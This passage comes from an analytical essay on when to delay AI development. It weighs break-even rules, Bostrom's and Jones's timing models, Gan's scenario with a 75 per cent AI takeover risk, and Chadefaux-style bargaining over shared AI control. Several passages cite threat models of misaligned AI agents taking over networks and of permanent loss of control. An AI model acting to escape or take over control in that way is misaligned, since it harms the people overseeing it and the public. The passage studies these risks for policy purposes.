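With the discount factor of 0.9 from the worked example, a half-year delay loses about 5.1 per cent. If a breakdown destroys 10 per cent of the value, as it does when A and B each lose 0.05, the delay has to cut the chance of one by about 51 percentage points. If a breakdown destroys half of the value, a cut of about 10 points is enough. (The rule is slightly too strict, because a delay also postpones any breakdown that still happens.)

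A and B lose much less if only the next model is delayed and they keep using the current one for all their ordinary work. If the next model would raise output by a fifth, a half-year delay means they lose only that extra fifth for half a year.

| What waits | Value lost | Cut needed if a breakdown destroys 10% | Cut needed if it destroys half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, for a year | 10% | 100 points | 20 points |
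| Everything, for half a year | 5.1% | 51 points | 10 points |
| Only the next model, for half a year | 0.9% | 9 points | 2 points |

Stopping everything for six weeks would cost 1.2 per cent, but a delay like Anthropic's, which affects only the next model's training, should cost much less.

Nobody can measure a 9-point fall in the chance of a breakdown, so the rule is most useful for rejecting bad ideas. For example, if a breakdown would destroy only a tenth of the value, stopping everything for a year would break even only if it cut the chance of a breakdown from 100% to zero.

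The calculation is easier for A and B because the test has a clear result. Spreading the fall of 0.30 in A's power over five years instead of one keeps A in the agreement, which saves the whole 10 per cent. If the capabilities that cause the fall would also raise output by a fifth, receiving them in five yearly portions instead of all at once after a year reduces the total value by about 2.8 per cent. The net gain to A and B is about 7 per cent.

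The answer depends heavily on *D*. Two companies that end their agreement may lose a few months and some legal fees. A breakdown that set off a race or a war between states could destroy far more. Most economic models of AI delay consider losses on that scale, but from catastrophes caused by AI rather than broken agreements between its owners.

### What people lose by waiting

About 170,000 people die every day, so about 31 million would die during a half-year delay. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) bases his case for speed on such figures. He compares superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease.

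In his simplest model, people have 40 years left to live on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Launching it at once then raises life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97 per cent. This limit depends on the size of the gain in lifespan. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 per cent.

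Bostrom also considers waiting while safety research reduces the risk. Let *x* be the risk today, *r* the rate at which it falls, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. The delay that gives people the most expected years of life is:

(1/*r*) × ln[*x*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

If this comes out negative, the best choice is to launch at once. With a risk of 20 per cent today and Bostrom's death rates, the formula gives these results:

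| Yearly cut in the risk | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 20% |
| 10% | 8 months | 19% |
| 50% | 2 years 7 months | 3% |
| 90% | 1 year 3 months | 1% |

Delays are longest when safety research moves at a moderate speed, because waiting achieves little if the research is very slow, and researchers soon finish the useful part if it is very fast.

Bostrom lists many ways a pause could backfire. If it comes too early, people may refuse another one later, when it would help more. An exemption for national security could move the work from companies to the military, and a pause that governments meant to be short could become permanent.

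He says openly that he counts only people alive today. That assumption probably matters more than any number in the model. In 2003 he argued that if future generations count too, even a very long delay can be right, provided it lowers the risk of extinction.

Waiting also slows economic growth. In *The AI Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2024) asked when society should continue rapid AI progress and when to stop. In his model, as Bostrom summarises it, a planner decides how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The answer depends heavily on how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer. According to a Markus' Academy (2023) summary of a lecture by Jones, he used logarithmic utility, in which every doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being.

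How long a planner should run a risky AI depends heavily on how quickly extra income loses its value to people. Suppose AI raises incomes by 10 per cent a year and carries a 1 per cent yearly risk of extinction, and people value a year of life at six times what they consume in it. If each doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being (logarithmic utility), the planner should run the AI for 40 years and accept a 33 per cent chance of extinction. If each doubling adds only half as much well-being as the one before, the planner should stop after four and a half years, at a risk of 4 per cent. The planner stops earlier because people who are already comfortable gain less from a third or fourth doubling but would lose just as much in an extinction.

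If AI also saves lives, the planner should accept much more risk, because the benefit and the loss are then both counted in lives. *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (Houlden, 2024) extended Jones's work to decisions about pausing. In August 2025, correcting an error in the code showed that some pauses were worthwhile after all.

### What waiting can save

Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He also worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of damage. Money can repair much of that damage, but a permanent loss of control over AI would leave nobody able to repair anything, which is the strongest reason to give up some benefits now.

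The economist Li Gan (2026) quantified this trade in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. In Gan's scenario, a company needs 18 months at full speed to get from AI that automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything. The scenario assumes a 75 per cent chance of an AI takeover along the way, a figure taken from an example by the AI Futures Project. It rests on that group's judgements rather than on measurements.

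The company could instead spend the first seven and a half months on safety research alone and then develop its models at the original speed. By then it would have more computers, so development would take a smaller share of them and leave more for safety and customers. In the scenario, this reduces the risk to 8 per cent. Customers lose 4.1 per cent of the value of the services over five years, but about half the value over the first two.

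Gan reports the two figures without weighing them against each other. By the break-even rule, giving up 4.1 per cent of the value to cut the risk by 67 percentage points is worthwhile if a catastrophe would destroy more than about 6 per cent of that value, and permanently losing control of AI would surely destroy more.

This favourable result depends on how much protection a month of safety research provides, which nobody has measured. If regulators have to allow for research that is only 69 per cent as productive as Gan assumes, the company would need a full year of safety work first. In the plan Gan examines for this case, customers lose 13 per cent of the five-year value and get nothing for the first two years. If safety research achieved nothing, a pause would only prolong the danger from models already in use.

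Bostrom and Gan also differ on when to wait. Bostrom would move quickly until very capable systems exist and then pause for some months or a few years, because researchers can learn most from studying those systems directly. In Gan's main scenario, the first months are the most valuable, since what researchers learn early protects everything that follows. Gan finds that a later pause is clearly better only if stronger models make safety research more productive and earlier knowledge goes out of date. Both conditions seem somewhat plausible, so the disagreement is hard to settle in advance.

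Waiting can also prolong a danger for A and B. If B holds the only keys, every extra month gives B another chance to lock A out, unless A uses the time to strengthen its own position.

People can also learn about a technology by waiting. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman studied how to regulate technologies whose dangers become clearer with time. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) call this learning by waiting. They add learning by doing, in which people discover a technology's effects by using it more. If most of the knowledge comes from use, people will learn little during a complete stop.

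Koh and Sanguanmoo find that the regulator gets the best guaranteed outcome, whatever the company privately knows, from a speed limit that it adjusts as evidence arrives. This is also the only rule with that guarantee that the regulator would never later want to replace, which makes it attractive to parties that cannot commit to keeping a rule. Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that nobody can scale the technology back and that the company is at least as keen to expand it as society is.

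### Why a rising party might accept a slower rise

B has to choose between the five-year schedule, worth 0.446 to it, and the 0.35 it would get after a break, because A would not keep cooperating through a fast rise in capability. B would even rather wait two years for the shared AI to start than break with A today. B's managers may compare the slow rise with a fast one in which A goes on cooperating, and ask A to compensate B for the difference, but B could not get that fast rise.

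States have sometimes made such a choice. Chadefaux describes how the 18th-century French minister Choiseul limited the rebuilding of the navy to two-thirds the size of Britain's to avoid provoking an attack. After the First World War, the United States was building a fleet that would soon have overtaken Britain's, but under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 it accepted limits and scrapped 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones.

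His model of such bargains has two periods. The rising party would win a war with probability *w*₁ in the first and *w*₂ in the second. Let *d* be the declining party's discount factor and *c* its cost of war. If the parties can bargain only over territory, they fight when:

*w*₂ > [(1 + *d*)*w*₁ + (1 − *d*)*c*] / *d*

With *d* at 0.9 and *c* at 0.05, a rising party that starts at 0.30 causes a war if it will reach more than about 0.64. This limit is much looser than the one-year limit of 0.15 for A and B, because there are only two periods and the first contains more than half of everything at stake.

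War never occurs in the model, however large the shift, if the parties can also trade the resources that decide who would win. The proof requires that these resources be useful only for fighting, and that the parties can divide them as finely as they like and transfer any amount.

### Where a bargain over power can fail

B's AI computers bring it income as well as power over A. Chadefaux expects that a country like China might refuse to slow its economic growth just to reassure its neighbours, and B might likewise refuse to switch off a data centre. Joint keys avoid much of this problem.

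Chadefaux proves that when the same resource provides both income and power, unequal patience can lead to war. A rising party that cares little about the future will not make large concessions now in return for a better position later. He suggests that a declining autocracy facing a rising democracy may be the most dangerous pair, because autocrats can often be more patient, but he has no data to test this.

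Among AI developers, the impatient party might be a company that has to raise money next spring, and its patient partner might be a government. The five-year schedule gives B most of its share late. If B's discount factor were 0.8 instead of 0.9, the schedule would be worth 0.28 to B, and B would leave for 0.35. The phased move to joint keys gives B a constant share of 44 per cent, which is worth 0.44 to B however impatient it is.

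Some kinds of power cannot be transferred, such as an army's morale or the experience of B's engineers. Chadefaux thinks this matters less than it seems, because such strengths mostly multiply material ones. If B's power depended equally on know-how and computers, B could offset a doubling of its know-how by giving up sole control of half its computers. This works less well if better methods let B do almost everything with very few machines.

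Other kinds of power can't be divided, such as a country's first nuclear weapon. B may be unable to give A half of a model that can break into any network. If B shares the whole model, B could feel threatened instead of A, but A could leave the agreement if it gets nothing. A and B can keep such a model in a neutral location under joint keys, but they have to arrange this before the model exists.

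Conceding does more harm to the party that concedes when third parties are involved. In Chadefaux's model with three states, anything that B gives up to satisfy one neighbour also weakens it against the other, so B may prefer to fight. For an AI company, the other neighbour could be a rival that keeps developing at full speed. The harm grows with the number of rivals. Chadefaux left alliances out of this model, but A and B could reduce the problem by agreeing that their joint computers will always be available to defend either party's business against outsiders.

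Domestic politics can also prevent a bargain. In 1930 the Japanese prime minister Hamaguchi signed a treaty limiting his country's navy, which many on the right and in the army regarded as treason, and someone tried to assassinate him. A chief executive who slows B down risks only their job, but a successor may reverse the decision. The same could happen after an election if B is a state. Control that B has already handed over protects A better than a timetable of future concessions, because a new leader would have to take that control back openly.

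### Ways to compensate B

A may still have to compensate B for slowing down, if only so that B's shareholders accept the slowdown. The compensation can take several forms.

| What B gets | Advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Money now | B does not have to trust A's later promises | B can spend it on computers and engineers outside the agreement |
| A larger share of output later | B will be strong enough to insist on it | It is worth little to an impatient B |
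| More computing time for customers now | B earns money while its research waits | B may use the time to improve its models |
| A gain elsewhere, such as sole rights in one market | It need not change power over the shared AI | Customers or rivals may end up paying for it |
| Joint control of something A owns | B gains security as well as income | It needs a neutral host and time to set up |

Computing time for customers is probably best to start with, because it also keeps the public cost of the delay low. Evaluators would have to check how B uses that computing time. Money is simpler, but it can defeat the purpose of the agreement if B uses it to gain power. A could pay it each quarter, after the evaluators confirm that B has kept to the limit.

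The amounts may be small. Even if the parties had planned on the highest workable share for A under the phased move to joint keys, A could give up only 4 percentage points of the output before it would do better by leaving.

A should not recover its costs by charging B a fee for every bit of progress. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, the best rule lets a company go up to the speed limit without penalty. A fee below the limit can make the company stop early even when further progress would be good for everyone.

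The European Coal and Steel Community is perhaps the most useful precedent for joint control. From 1951, France, West Germany and their partners placed two industries essential for war under a shared authority that could inspect them and impose fines. Chadefaux points out that this let Germany's economy grow, whereas the Treaty of Versailles had held it back. The authority could not physically stop a cheat, but it could warn the others early. (The members also wanted the trade, which must have made the arrangement easier to accept.)

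### People outside the agreement

Compensation between the parties can be terrible for everyone else. Russia's victories over Turkey from 1769 onwards alarmed Austria, and Chadefaux describes how the powers restored the balance in 1772 by dividing up parts of Poland, with Austria taking Polish land as its compensation. A and B would do something similar on a much smaller scale if they kept the peace by holding back a medical tool that neither of them needed.

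The break-even rule should therefore count outsiders. In the earlier example, A and B gain about 7 per cent of the AI's value by slowing down. If patients and customers lose 10 per cent of that value because of the delay, slowing down is good for the parties but bad overall. The rule should also include any losses outsiders would suffer from a breakdown.

According to Bostrom, people who are old, sick or poor should generally want superintelligence sooner than people who are young and comfortable, because they have less time to wait and less to lose. The directors who agree on a delay will mostly be healthy and well paid, so they may underestimate the harm it does. Self-interest can also lead people to move too fast. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) found that selfish people who value their own survival should take bigger gambles with AI than would be right for humanity.

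No later payment can help a patient who dies during the delay. The best protection is to keep useful applications moving and slow down only the work that shifts power. For medicines, regulation may cause a longer delay than slowing AI would. Amodei notes that a drug typically takes seven to eight years to pass through American or European regulation. He wants regulators to decide now what evidence they would need before letting AI simulations replace some tests, such as those for toxicity and the right dose. If this saved a year, patients would still get the drug sooner even if AI were delayed by six months.

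For losses that money can cover, Amodei's proposals for workers who lose their jobs to AI could serve as a model. They include insurance for people forced into lower-paid jobs, government income support funded by taxes on the relevant companies or capital gains, and investment accounts for everyone. He designed them for people harmed by fast progress, but A and B could pay 1 per cent of the output into a similar fund for people harmed by their delay and still keep most of the 7 per cent they gain.

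Outsiders also need a way to object before a delay does harm. A hospital, for instance, could ask the evaluators to exempt a diagnostic tool from the limit and get an answer within 30 days. The evaluators should grant the request if the tool can run without giving B a better model for its own research. As with the release stages, neither A nor B should have a veto.
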